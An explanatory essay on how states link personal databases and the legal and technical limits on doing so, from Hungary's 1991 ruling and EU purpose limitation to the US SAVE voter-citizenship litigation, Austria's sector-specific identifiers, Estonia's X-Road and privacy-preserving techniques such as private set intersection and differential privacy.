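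Article 35's ban on a single number has not stopped Portuguese authorities from numbering people. Since 2007 the citizen card has carried separate civil, tax, social security and health numbers, and anyone who lawfully copies all of them can match the corresponding files. Shops and landlords also ask for the tax number, so it has become a common identifier in private business. Article 35 protects people well against a law that openly creates a single number, but it does little to stop another number from gradually coming into general use.

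Communist Hungary had given every resident a personal number, which offices used for almost everything. In decision 15/1991 the new Constitutional Court ruled that a uniform number for unrestricted use was unconstitutional. It reasoned that such a number makes it easy to join data collected for different purposes, usually without the person's knowledge, and leaves people exposed to officials who know far more about them than they know about the officials. The Court also held that the state may not collect personal data without a specific purpose and decide later how to use it. It annulled the rules behind the number, but parliament did not replace it with separate numbers for different fields until 1996.

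When the Court made this decision in 1991, anybody in Hungary could challenge a law, even without being affected by it. A new constitution ended that right in 2012. The government also closed the office of the independent data protection commissioner before his term was over. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that this had broken EU law, but by then he had been out of office for more than two years. Although the 1991 decision limited the data, a later majority could still weaken its enforcement.

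### Purpose limitation in EU law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, extends purpose limitation to companies as well as public bodies. An organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later use them in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. To judge compatibility, it has to consider how closely the old and new purposes are connected, how sensitive the data are, what people could expect when they provided the data, and how the new use might affect them. A clinic could use its appointment list to remind patients of a check-up but could not sell the list to an insurer.

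The compatibility test does not apply if the person consents or if a necessary and proportionate law permits the new use to protect one of a long list of public interests. These include security, criminal investigation, taxation, public health and social security, which cover most of the reasons a government might have for linking files. Police work falls under a separate directive that lets officers reuse data for other police purposes if a law allows it, and national security lies outside both sets of rules. The EU has likewise used its own lawmaking power to link data, deciding in 2019 to connect its border, visa, asylum and police databases, mainly to identify people from outside the EU.

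Courts can still reject a law that goes too far. The Netherlands allowed its authorities to combine 17 categories of data, including tax, debt and housing records, in a system called SyRI that looked for people likely to commit welfare fraud. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law violated the European Convention on Human Rights, chiefly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. Civil society groups brought the case, which the people SyRI had flagged could hardly have done because the authorities did not have to tell them.

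Consent is a weak safeguard when people cannot easily refuse. According to the GDPR, people rarely consent freely to requests from a public authority. Large platforms have similar power over their users. The Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms from combining a user's data from different services without consent, and Meta responded by asking users to either agree or pay for a subscription. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million because this did not give users a real choice.

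People can complain to a data protection authority or go to court, and unlike Cooper they can claim compensation for distress. The authority can order an organisation to stop processing data and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined, and Germany generally exempts them, so public bodies often face no threat of a fine.

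In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes in its Digital Omnibus package. Research and statistics would count as compatible purposes without a further test, and the definition of research would include work that also serves commercial interests. The present law already presumes that research is compatible, so the wider definition may matter more, because a company could argue that almost any product development is research. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the final text.

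### What the rules cost

Limits on linking databases can lead the state to pay people who have died. American law long kept the Treasury from checking payments against Social Security's complete list of deaths, until Congress gave it access for three years. The Treasury reported that it prevented or recovered $31 million in improper payments in the first five months. At that rate, the total would be about $74 million a year, which is a real saving but only about 0.05% of the $162 billion in improper payments that federal auditors estimated for 2024. The link also posed little risk to privacy, because the list mainly concerns people who can no longer be harmed.

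The harm to research can be greater. A Canadian stroke registry had to ask each patient for consent, and Jack Tu and colleagues reported the results in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2004. Only 39% of eligible patients took part in the first phase and 51% in the second, often because staff could not reach the others before they died or went home. Among those who took part, 6.9% died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of those who did not, so the registry would have made strokes seem much less deadly than they were. Asking for consent also cost about half a million Canadian dollars over two years.

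Ontario later allowed the registry to collect records without consent, subject to privacy safeguards. The German census judgment had made a similar exception for research, and the GDPR has one too. The stroke study is therefore a strong argument against requiring individual consent for medical statistics, but a much weaker one against purpose limitation.

No comparable measurement exists for police platforms. Police in Hesse run thousands of hessenDATA searches a year, which indicates that officers find the platform useful, but does not show how many crimes it prevented or how many of the same leads a slower search would have found. A state could find out by recording, for each search, what the officers already knew and what the platform added. The written explanations that the Court required in 2023 would have been a good starting point.

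## Did the law hold when the United States linked federal databases?

The Privacy Act's hardest test began in 2025, when President Trump's second administration started linking large databases that agencies had kept apart for decades. Judges found several of these links unlawful, but higher courts have let much of the sharing continue while the cases are pending.

### Social Security, tax and health records

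On 20 March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to eliminate "information silos". The order required them to give designated officials full access to unclassified records, share records with one another and seek data from state programmes that receive federal money. The stated aim of finding waste and fraud is reasonable, as the savings from checking Treasury payments against the list of deaths suggest. Most lawsuits have challenged particular data transfers rather than the order itself.

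The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team Trump set up to cut spending, sought access to Social Security records, which cover nearly everyone in the country. A judge in Maryland restricted its access, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court lifted the restrictions while the case continued. In January 2026 the Justice Department disclosed that a DOGE team member at the Social Security Administration had signed an agreement with a political group that wanted to analyse voter rolls and overturn election results in some states. The agency had seen no evidence that the group received its data. Later rulings made it easier to sue. A full federal appeals court held in 2026 that improper disclosure of Social Security data injures people even if they do not know about it, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

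In April 2025 the IRS, the tax authority, agreed to give immigration officers the addresses of people they were looking for. The officers asked for about 1.28 million addresses that summer and received some 47,000. A judge in Washington suspended the sharing in November. But in 2026 an appeals court ruled in a separate case that the tax code clearly authorises such disclosures, so the plaintiffs could not challenge the agreement that implemented them.

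Health officials also gave immigration authorities records from Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. In August 2025 a judge in California blocked this for the states that had sued. In December he allowed the government to share basic details, such as addresses and immigration status, but not medical information.

### From immigrants to everyone

Much more is known about SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs. Congress called for it in 1986 so that agencies could check whether immigrants qualified for benefits, and states have also used it to check voters since 2005. It searched mainly DHS's own immigration records. Officials could look up only one person at a time and had to enter a DHS-issued number, such as an alien registration number. Most people born in the United States have no such number,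 so SAVE could not confirm that they were citizens.

Several states found this almost useless for checking voters, and Florida and Texas sued the department in 2024 to make it improve the system. On 25 March 2025 Trump ordered the department to help states identify unqualified voters, and told the Social Security Administration to open its databases for that purpose. A new version of SAVE began operating on 22 May. It could search Social Security records, so it covered citizens born in the country. It accepted full Social Security numbers or just the last four digits, and let a state upload its entire voter list at once.

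| From | To | What they send |
|---|---|---|
| State | DHS | Name, date of birth, full or partial Social Security number, reason for the check, and any immigration number the state has |
| DHS | Social Security | The voter's details |
| Social Security | DHS | Whether the name, birth date and number each match; the full number if the state sent four digits; a citizenship code; state or country of birth; any alien registration number; whether the person is dead |
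| DHS | State | "U.S. Citizen", "Deceased", an immigration status, or a request for more information |

SAVE is a federated query, because the two agencies keep their own databases. But according to the D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), every person checked has a record that the department keeps for ten years. The department also receives full Social Security numbers that it did not have before. These records therefore form a new central dataset, which now covers a large share of the country's voters. In fiscal year 2025, SAVE processed about 200 million queries of all kinds, eight times as many as the year before.

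### Why the check flags citizens

Wrong links are not the main problem here. SAVE usually finds the right person's record, but the record may be out of date.

Suppose a woman came to the United States as a student and applied for a Social Security number. The agency recorded that she was a foreigner with limited permission to work. Ten years later she became a citizen. She does not have to tell Social Security until she needs a replacement card or claims a benefit, and the change may not affect her benefits. When her state uploads its voter list, her name, birth date and number match her Social Security record, but the citizenship code still lists her as a foreign student.

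The department that runs SAVE also handles naturalisation, so it should have a record that she is a citizen, but it needs her alien registration number to find that record automatically. Solicitor General Sauer explains in *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* that if the state or Social Security supplies the number, SAVE searches 16 more government systems. If these do not confirm that she is a citizen, an analyst searches for her by hand, in paper files if necessary. Without the number, the automatic search stops and the state receives a request for it. Election offices seldom have the number either. Under the department's standard agreement, they must then ask the voter for proof of citizenship.

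Both agencies knew about this weakness. Social Security warned that its citizenship data were accurate for its own programmes but that "if used later for other purposes, it may not be current". In internal reviews in July and September 2025, the department warned of "incomplete or false results". This is a practical argument for purpose limitation that has little to do with privacy. An agency keeps data only as accurate as its own work requires, and officials who reuse the data may need much greater accuracy.

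Correcting the record in advance can be difficult. One naturalised voter in Virginia tried to update their Social Security record before the November 2025 elections and failed.

### How many voters, and how many mistakes

The government told the Supreme Court that the new SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 of them, about one in 2,300, as potential noncitizens, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). An Associated Press report published by PBS News, *Supreme Court lets Trump administration use revamped federal voter eligibility database* (2026), says SAVE had checked at least 67 million registrations.

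The government's figure does not separate noncitizens from citizens with outdated records. Officials in Travis County, Texas, which includes most of Austin, investigated 97 voters whom SAVE had flagged. They found that at least 10%, and probably up to 21%, were citizens (between 10 and 20 people). The district court's ruling cites a higher figure of 25% from an earlier investigation in the same county. Texas did not dispute that figure.

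If the county's range of 10% to 21% held everywhere, between 2,900 and 6,000 of the 28,635 would be citizens. One county is a poor sample of 26 states, so the true number could be well outside that range. Some of the remaining people in Travis County may also have been citizens whose status officials could not confirm.

Even 6,000 mistakes among 65 million voters would be fewer than one in 10,000. But naturalised citizens bear nearly all of the risk, because Social Security normally lists people born in the country as citizens. If up to a fifth of the flags are wrong, a flagged registration deserves a closer look, but the flag is a poor reason to cancel it.

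The case for the check is still fairly strong. Federal law requires states to keep accurate voter rolls and bars noncitizens from voting in federal elections. Asking one voter in 2,300 for documents is far less of a burden than asking everyone. The check also finds voters who have died, and a few hundred ineligible voters could decide a close local race. However, the results are not evidence of a large problem. Even if every flag were correct, noncitizens would make up 0.04% of the voters checked, and those flagged are registered but have not necessarily voted.

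### The ruling of June 2026

The League of Women Voters, which registers people to vote, and the privacy group EPIC sued in September 2025. In November Judge Sparkle Sooknanan refused to suspend the new system because the plaintiffs had not shown that it would cause irreparable harm. States kept checking their voter lists, and the plaintiffs then found four naturalised citizens in Texas whom SAVE had flagged. Two kept their registrations by sending proof of citizenship. Texas cancelled the other two registrations, and both people were still off the rolls when they gave sworn statements.

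On 22 June 2026, Judge Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set aside the new version of SAVE. She held that it violated a confidentiality rule for Social Security numbers and the Privacy Act's limits on disclosure. Social Security had collected the data to administer benefits and to determine who may work, and she saw no connection between those purposes and checking voters. The government argued that Social Security issues the numbers and so had not collected them. She answered that it collects a record as soon as it attaches a number to someone's name and other details.

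The agencies had also broken the Act's rule that the public gets 30 days to comment before a new use begins. The department published its notice on 31 October 2025, more than five months after the launch, and Social Security followed on 12 November. The department's notice made the system effective immediately, with new uses of the data to begin on 1 December, the last day for comments, regardless of the comments received. Internal documents from that summer had described the system as "not in compliance" with the Act.

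The Privacy Act does not expressly let a court stop an unlawful disclosure. Sooknanan held that plaintiffs can use a more general law, the Administrative Procedure Act, to have a whole system annulled. This technical point may be the part of the ruling that matters most for future cases. The government says it gets around limits that Congress chose. If higher courts agree, people could still claim damages afterwards, but the Privacy Act would do little to stop a link that is still running.

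### The appeals court refuses a stay

The government switched off the new features and asked the appeals court for a stay, an order that suspends a ruling during an appeal. On 4 September the D.C. Circuit refused by two votes to one. The government had raised its main arguments about Social Security numbers only after losing, and had then ignored Sooknanan's invitation to put them to her properly. The majority also found the arguments unconvincing. It said, for example, that it is "plainly a disclosure" when a state submits four digits of a number and Social Security sends the department all nine.

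Judge Gregory Katsas dissented. The confidentiality rule covers only records that officials obtain or keep under laws passed since October 1990, and he pointed out that Social Security numbers date from a 1935 law and citizenship questions from a 1972 law. The majority replied that later laws have changed how the agency collects and verifies its data, and that the government had not shown which law governs the entries SAVE uses. It was also unclear what in the rule, as the government read it, would stop the agency from publishing every number it holds. Katsas's reading of the dates is simpler, but it would leave the rule protecting very little.

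A court in Florida had meanwhile ordered the opposite. In November 2025, while the case in Washington was still running, the department had settled Florida's lawsuit by promising Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio that it would keep the new features. A judge in Florida enforced that promise in July 2026, so the department restored the features for those four states. The settlement required the department to keep a link it already wanted, and the people whose data it shared had no say in the settlement.

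### The government's case and the Supreme Court's stay

In his application to the Supreme Court, Sauer argued that the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they had no injury of their own that a court could remedy. He wrote that SAVE removes nobody from the voter rolls. According to him, it never reports that a person is not a citizen, only that the government could not confirm citizenship, and the states decide what to do next. He also argued that sharing Social Security data between federal agencies causes no injury that courts recognise. The first point is formally correct but weak, because under the department's own agreement, states are to demand proof from everyone whose citizenship SAVE does not confirm.

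Sauer's better argument relies on a 1996 law that requires the department to answer when a state asks about someone's citizenship. The law also bars other government bodies from restricting the exchange of such information, "notwithstanding" any other law. The department can hardly answer a question about a citizen born in Ohio from immigration files alone. The D.C. Circuit had replied that a duty to answer questions does not allow the department to use records that another law makes confidential. In the same 1996 legislation, Congress expressly allowed Social Security to match numbers for employers checking whether people may work, and limited how anyone could use the results. Congress would have had little reason to write those limits if the agency could already share the data freely.

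On 25 September the justices granted the stay by six votes to three. According to NPR, the majority reasoned that Sooknanan's order kept the government from checking individual voters, even though such checks remained lawful before the midterm elections. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, objected that the majority had not considered the harm to naturalised citizens who might lose their registrations or have to prove their citizenship before voting.

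The stay leaves open whether SAVE is lawful. It lasts until the D.C. Circuit has decided the appeal and the justices have dealt with any further petition, according to the Supreme Court docket for *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026). As of 29 November, the docket listed no further action. The stay probably had little effect on the elections of 3 November, because federal law forbids states from systematically removing voters in the 90 days before a federal election. That restriction has now ended in most states, so they can use SAVE for mass removals while the stay lasts.

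### Lists of every adult citizen

In March 2026 Trump ordered the department to compile a list of the adult citizens in each state and send it to the state's officials. SAVE checks people when an agency asks, but these lists would also cover states that never asked, and together they would come close to a national population register. A judge in Massachusetts blocked the order, but on 24 August the Supreme Court stayed that ruling too. In *Trump v. California*, the justices treated the order as an internal instruction that demands nothing of anyone outside the executive branch, so the lawsuit was premature. They did not decide whether the order is lawful, and wrote only that "time will tell" whether the government's later measures would be, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump voting executive order to move forward pending challenges*. Jackson noted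 in dissent that the government had not defended the order's lawfulness before the Court, as JURIST's *US Supreme Court lifts block on Trump mail voting executive order* (2026) reports.

Supporters stress that states do not have to use the lists. One supporter, Jason Snead of the Honest Elections Project, says in *Will Supreme Court Ruling Make It Harder for Noncitizens to Vote?* (Lucas, 2026) that the government does not want to be complicit in fraud by sending ballots to noncitizens. But according to CyberScoop, the order directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who issue ballots to ineligible voters. An election official who ignores a list therefore risks prosecution, even if the list is wrong.

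### Late notices and slow courts

The notice rule is meant to give people a chance to object before a system starts, but it failed to do so with the new SAVE. It gave Sooknanan a clear ground for annulling the system, because checking compliance only requires comparing the dates of the notice and the launch. But she ruled 13 months after the launch, and the agencies faced no penalty for the months in between. The rule would be harder to ignore if a court had to suspend any new link until the agency had published its notice and read the comments.

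The new features ran for 396 of the 491 days between the launch and the Supreme Court's stay. Sooknanan's order kept them off for the other 95 days, and for fewer in the four states with a settlement. By the time she ruled, states had checked more than 67 million voters, according to Democracy Docket's *In latest win for voters, appeals court rejects bid to revive DHS*. A court order to stop sharing data cannot easily undo what officials have already learned from the data or done with them.

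The rules on who may sue, and when, add to the delay. The League failed in November 2025, when it could show only a risk, and won in June 2026, after Texas had cancelled the registrations of citizens. Opponents of the citizenship lists face the same difficulty: they were too early in August, but the department will already have joined the data by the time it uses a list against someone.

The League's case also depended on Texas writing to the voters it suspected, because that was how they learned something was wrong. Officials who use the same data for an investigation need not tell anyone. According to PBS News, the administration acknowledged in court filings that the department still used Social Security data "in certain cases" to look for illegal voting while Sooknanan's order was in force. In August the department also began its own search for noncitizens on state voter rolls. A federal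 whistleblower described the search as rushed and full of errors, while the department says it is working "diligently and professionally", and outsiders can hardly judge who is right.

### Which harms are proven?

Because of outdated federal records, Texas demanded proof of citizenship from at least four citizens and cancelled the registrations of two of them. Travis County found at least ten citizens among its 97 flagged voters. The government denies that sharing the data was unlawful, but does not deny that the agencies shared it. In the DOGE case, the Justice Department itself disclosed the agreement with the political group.

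The evidence does not show that SAVE changed the result of an election or that officials used it to pick out their opponents. Most of the errors affect naturalised citizens because of how Social Security updates its files, and nothing in the court rulings suggests that anyone designed the check to exclude them. The number of citizens who lost a chance to vote is also unknown, since some of the people states removed will have registered again in time.

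Other harms are possible but nobody has measured them. Some naturalised citizens may decide not to register because Texas refers suspected noncitizens who have voted to its attorney general for investigation. A later administration could also use the ten years of stored checks for something other than elections. By then the department would hold the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of tens of millions of voters, and a record of which ones may be noncitizens.

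### States that kept their data

States decide whether to use SAVE, and about half have not used the new version to check their voters. The Justice Department has also sued states to obtain their voter data. When States United, a group that opposes the demands, counted the lawsuits, judges had decided 11 of the 31 and rejected the department's demands in all 11. A Pennsylvania judge concluded from officials' public statements that they were on a "fishing expedition".

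At least for now, these refusals have kept more data from the federal government than the Privacy Act has. A state that withholds its voter list does not have to prove that anyone was harmed, and the federal government must go to court to get the list. Delay then helps the people challenging SAVE, whereas it otherwise works against them.

But a state can block access only to data that the federal government doesn't already hold. The federal government has Social Security, tax and immigration records, so the department could draw up a list of citizens without any state's help. States also depend on federal money. The Justice Department has sued officials in Kentucky, Pennsylvania, Michigan and Minnesota for data on people who applied for food assistance, a programme that the federal government largely funds. And a state's refusal protects only its own residents. Most of the voters whom SAVE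 checked live in states with Republican governments that wanted the check, so in Texas, for example, no state official was willing to refuse on behalf of naturalised citizens.

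## Can technical design limit the power of a data holder?

The states that withheld their voter lists from the federal government limited its power because it didn't have the data. Engineers try to get the same effect by designing systems whose operator doesn't have the data, can't read it or can't link it. Such a system protects people as soon as it starts running, without a lawsuit. But someone can always change the system, and who can do so varies greatly between designs.

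### Data the holder does not have

In 2016 a US grand jury demanded records on a user of Signal, a messaging app. Its operator could supply only the dates when the user had created the account and last connected. Not collecting data protects people from the operator, from thieves and from any later government. An operator can still start collecting data later, but it cannot recover earlier activity that it never recorded.

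Early deletion protects all data older than the time limit. A police force that keeps licence-plate readings for seven days would leave a new government one week of recorded car journeys, while one that keeps them for five years would leave about 260 times as much. Deletion fails if copies survive, as they did in Dutch town halls after the war. Engineers can make backups unreadable by encrypting each record with its own key and then destroying the key, but any copies that someone has already decrypted remain readable. A court can also stop deletion. In May 2025 an American judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, and the order applied to new chats until September.

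Storing data on people's own devices, as Google now does with location histories, keeps the data in existence but no longer in one place. The police can still seize a suspect's phone and unlock it, but they can no longer start from a place and find the people who were there, as geofence warrants allowed. The company that writes the phone's software could restore that ability with an update that uploads the data.

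With end-to-end encryption, the sender's phone encrypts a message so that only the recipient's phone can decrypt it. The company carrying the message sees only unreadable text, as does a thief or police officer who gets into its servers. All of them can still see who writes to whom, as with WhatsApp, unless the company avoids recording that too. The company could also weaken the protection with an update, and governments press companies to do so. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest encryption for cloud backups to new users in Britain. According to press reports, the British government had secretly ordered it to provide access.

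### Austria's different number for every office

A tax office has to collect data on people's incomes, but designers can make its files hard to link with those of other offices. Since 2004, Austria has identified the same person by a different number in each area of government. Fachathaler and Lohninger (2022), in *Stammzahlenregisterbehördenverordnung 2022*, a comment for the digital rights group epicenter.works, call this a firewall between the state's databases.

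Theuermann (2019), in *Austrian E-Government Infrastructure*, works through an example:

1. The central population register gives each resident a twelve-digit number, here 000247681888.
2. A central body, the source number authority, encrypts this number with a secret key. The result is the person's source number, Qq03dPrgcHsx3G0lKSH6SQ==.
3. The authority adds a code for the area of government, such as BW for building and housing.
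4. It puts the combined text through a one-way function, which always turns the same input into the same output but which nobody can practically run backwards. The output, j/NxdRQhp+tNyE9WhHdBSYuy3hA=, is the number that housing offices use.

With the code for taxes or health, the last step produces a completely different number. A health office therefore cannot work out a patient's tax number from the number it has, as A-SIT Plus' *ID Austria Technisches Whitepaper* (2021) explains. If the health office needs to ask the tax office about her, the authority sends the health office her tax number, encrypted so that only the tax office can read it.

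Step 2 needs the secret key because otherwise anyone with a list of housing numbers could find out which residents they belong to. There are only a trillion possible twelve-digit numbers, and a modern graphics card could run them all through the one-way function within minutes.

This design stops two offices, or a thief who has stolen both sets of files, from joining the files by number. They can still join them by name and birth date, usually with some wrong links, unless the offices stop storing those details. Names and birth dates are also easy to obtain. In 2020 a hacker offered for sale the names, birth dates and addresses of virtually everyone in Austria, according to Reuters' *Dutch hacker obtained virtually all Austrians’ personal data, police say* (2023). The data came from the agency that collected the broadcasting fee. A contractor's employee had used the real data in a test and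 left the database unprotected online, ITPro's *Dutch hacker steals data from virtually entire population of Austria* reports.

Austria's source number authority can undo the whole separation. *bPk#* (Krenn, Lesaignoux and Ramacher, 2026) notes that it alone can link a person's numbers across areas or identify the person behind a number, and it handles more than 2.5 billion queries a year. It used to be part of the country's independent data protection authority, but a 2018 bill moved its tasks to a government minister (HELP.gv.at, *E-Government-Gesetz*, 2018). The minister may have the Interior Ministry do the calculations (JUSLINE, *§ 7 E-GovG Stammzahlenregisterbehörde*), and Chancellor Stocker (2026) confirmed to parliament in May 2026 that this is one of the ministry's tasks. The Interior Ministry also runs the population register and the police. No evidence has emerged that it has misused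 this position, but the separation depends on the ministry from which a political opponent would most need protection.

The system has also become more centralised. The old citizen card carried the person's source number, so a login did not have to go through the authority. With its successor, ID Austria, the authority calculates the number at each login. According to Krenn and colleagues, the authority therefore learns who uses which service, when and how often. They propose letting people's devices calculate the numbers and prove mathematically that the numbers are genuine, which takes under five milliseconds. The authority would see much less, but it could still link people's data.

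Logs are supposed to deter misuse, but Fachathaler and Lohninger objected that the government's 2022 draft rules for the authority required logs without requiring anyone to check them. The draft also let the authority send an office the records of up to five people when a query did not clearly identify one, so officials could have seen all of those records without finding the right person.

Germany's Constitutional Court warned against a uniform personal number in 1983, but a law now provides for one identification number in 51 registers, as the state of Thuringia explained in a letter to its municipalities.

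### Estonia's separate databases

Estonia also uses one personal code everywhere, and the code is not secret. It relies instead on keeping databases separate and recording every exchange between them. The exchanges run over X-Road, a network the state has used since 2001.

Suppose a police officer looks up a driving licence. A police server signs and encrypts the request and sends it directly to the transport authority. The authority's server checks the signature and whether the police may make this kind of request, then returns a signed answer. Both servers log the exchange. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the state agency supervising the network controls how the exchange happens but does not access the data, according to openparliament.ca. Nortal, a software company, counted 1,083 active organisations on the network between December 2025 and May 2026. Government bodies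 accounted for three quarters of the traffic.

People can see on a state website who has used their data. However, the Information System Authority's *Data tracker* explains that each database's owner must build the connection to this service, so the completeness of the overview depends on the owners. A signed request also proves only who made it. A person has to judge whether the requester had a good reason, and in the most serious known case nobody checked.

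That case concerned bank statements, which several Estonian agencies could request from banks through the new Enforcement Register. The register began operating before the government had issued rules for it. The Office of the Chancellor of Justice's *2024/2025 Overview of the Chancellor of Justice of Estonia Activities* (2026) reports that the agencies made tens of thousands of queries between January 2024 and February 2025. The laws were so vague that the agencies had no clear legal basis for obtaining statements, the account holders did not know about the queries, and no outside body checked them. The Financial Intelligence Unit, which looks for money laundering, obtained about 2,000 full statements although the law entitled it only to basic account details, according to Via Baltica's *Estonia*. Baltic News' *LHV demanding damages of €247 million from FIU over banking data access* reports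 that one bank, LHV, has announced a claim for €247.5 million and says the unit unlawfully accessed its clients' statements 1,289 times from 2020 to 2025.

The banks' systems answered queries automatically, so officials could get the data without merging the banks' databases and without a bank employee having to decide whether to refuse. The Chancellor of Justice, Ülle Madise, who has the power to inspect, prompted the correction. Within days of her publishing her findings in July 2025, the government issued the missing rules and proposed that the Data Tracker should also show these queries. The Finance Ministry drafted a new law on access, but Madise found it still unconstitutional. According to ERR News' *Justice chancellor*, the Financial Intelligence Unit and the tax board could not use the register to see bank data until the law changed.

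The Financial Intelligence Unit also wants to pool data from several state registers and search it for signs of money laundering. Madise objects on broader grounds. In her view, the saying that an honest person has nothing to fear is true only while the rule of law holds, the registers stay decentralised and somebody supervises the people in power.

### Matching lists without showing them

Sometimes two organisations have a good reason to compare their lists but should not see each other's. Private set intersection lets them find the names that appear on both lists without revealing the rest. One method works because raising a number to two powers in turn gives the same result in either order.

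Suppose a clinic has treated Anna and Ben, and a cancer registry lists Ben and Cem. A public rule turns the names into numbers: Anna is 2, Ben is 3 and Cem is 7. The clinic's secret exponent is 3 and the registry's is 5. Each time either of them raises a number to its secret exponent, it keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23.

| | Anna (clinic) | Ben (clinic) | Ben (registry) | Cem (registry) |
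|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting number | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| After the owner's secret exponent | 8 | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| After the other side's exponent too | 16 | 12 | 12 | 14 |

The clinic sends 8 and 4. The registry returns them as 16 and 12, and sends its own 13 and 17, which the clinic turns into 12 and 14. Because 12 appears in both results, the clinic knows that Ben, its second patient, is in the registry. It also knows that the registry has one other entry, but not whose. Real systems use vastly larger numbers so that nobody can work out the secret exponents.

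This works only if both data owners write a name identically. To match names with errors, programs for privacy-preserving record linkage break each name into pairs of adjacent letters and encode the pairs with a secret that the two owners share. "Petersen" and "Peterson" have five of their seven pairs in common, so their codes are similar, and a third organisation can compare them without seeing the names. The codes leak some information, because the most common code probably belongs to the most common surname. Researchers have repeatedly used such patterns to recover names.

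Both methods are designed to find the people who appear on both lists, so they protect everyone else but do little for those people. A participant can also cheat by adding names to its own list. If the police enter every resident of the country, the intersection is the clinic's complete list of patients. Apple's 2021 plan to compare photos on people's phones with known images of child abuse used a form of private set intersection and raised a similar concern. Critics pointed out that a government could demand the addition of other pictures, such as protest symbols, and users would be unable to tell. Apple abandoned the plan in 2022, partly because of this concern.

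The risk is smaller when the result is a statistic. In 2015 Estonian researchers wanted to know whether students who work are less likely to graduate on time, which meant linking ten million tax records with half a million education records. The software split every value into three random-looking parts and gave one part to each of three organisations. An income of 2,000, for example, might be split into 812, 5,377 and −4,189. The organisations' computers linked the records and calculated the statistics from these parts, and no organisation ever held a readable record. The three organisations could have reconstructed the records by pooling their parts, so the protection lasts only as long as they remain independent.

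### Differential privacy

Even a published statistic can expose someone. If a town reports 40 HIV patients on Monday and 41 on Tuesday, anyone who knows that only Maria moved there between the two reports can work out her diagnosis. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, adds random noise to published statistics so that one person's record hardly affects them.

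Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in one person's record, and let *M* be the randomised program that answers the question. The program is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible answers,

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

In words, including Maria can make any answer at most e<sup>ε</sup> times as likely. Epsilon (ε) therefore measures how much an answer may reveal. Suppose a neighbour thinks there is a 10% chance that Maria has HIV. The answer can raise this estimate to at most about 11% if ε is 0.1, and to 23% if ε is 1. If ε is 5, the limit is 94%, which offers hardly any protection. For a simple count, the noise that guarantees a given ε has an average size of 1/ε, so with ε at 0.1 the town's figure would be off by ten on average.

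Someone who asked the same question many times could average out the noise, just as averaging reduced the errors in a phone's position. The epsilons of separate answers therefore add up, and whoever runs the system has to stop answering when the total reaches a set limit.

The US Census Bureau used differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures, for its 2020 tables. This protects people from readers of the tables, but the Bureau still has everyone's exact answers and can look up any household. Only the law stops the Bureau from sharing them, and Congress suspended that law in 1942. The noise also hides individuals much better than groups. For a group of 50 people, an ε of 0.1 has the effect of an ε of 5, and a higher ε means weaker protection. A map of the blocks where many Japanese Americans lived would therefore have remained quite usable with such noise added.

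One variant does limit the holder, because each phone randomises its owner's answer before sending it and the holder can't tell which answers are true. For a yes-or-no question, the phone might send the true answer with a probability of three quarters and the opposite answer otherwise, which gives an ε of about 1.1. Each person can then plausibly deny the recorded answer. However, the results are less accurate. In a survey of 10,000 people, the estimated number of "yes" answers would typically be off by almost 90, compared with about one if a trusted office added the noise to the final count.

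### Contact tracing as a test

In spring 2020 many governments wanted phone apps that would warn people who had been near someone with Covid. Engineers proposed two designs for the same task, so their results are unusually easy to compare. In both designs, phones continually broadcast short codes over Bluetooth and store the codes they receive.

In the central design, a government server issues the codes and records whose they are. When someone tests positive, her phone uploads the codes it has received, and the server identifies and warns the people she met. In the decentralised design, which a group of European researchers published as DP-3T, each phone generates its own codes from a secret key that changes daily. A person who tests positive uploads only her own keys. Every other phone downloads these keys, works out the codes from them, and checks whether it has received any of those codes,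 so the server gets no record of who met whom.

Central designs had the advantage that health officials could telephone contacts instead of relying on them to act on an alert, and epidemiologists could study how the virus spread. The cryptographer Serge Vaudenay also showed that the decentralised DP-3T design has weaknesses. Someone who notes when and where each code arrived can later work out which acquaintance tested positive. This puts users' privacy at risk from people around them, whereas the central design puts it at risk from the state.

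Apple and Google largely settled the dispute by building support for the decentralised design into their phones and refusing to relax their Bluetooth restrictions for centralised apps. Britain's centralised app detected only 4% of iPhones in a trial, and the government dropped it. Germany had already switched to the decentralised design. The companies' decision protected people from their governments, but it also showed that two companies could overrule elected governments on a question of public health. A study in *Nature* estimated that Britain's later decentralised app prevented several hundred thousand infections in its first three months.

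Singapore kept a central design, TraceTogether, and in June 2020 a minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, promised that the government would use its data only for contact tracing. In January 2021, when almost 80% of residents were using the system, the government told parliament that the police could demand the data under the general law on criminal procedure. It emerged that they had already done so in a murder case. Balakrishnan said he had not thought of that law when he made the promise. A new law in February limited police access to seven kinds of serious crime. Under DP-3T, the same demand would have produced a list of random codes that the government could not have traced to anyone without also obtaining the phones that had sent them.

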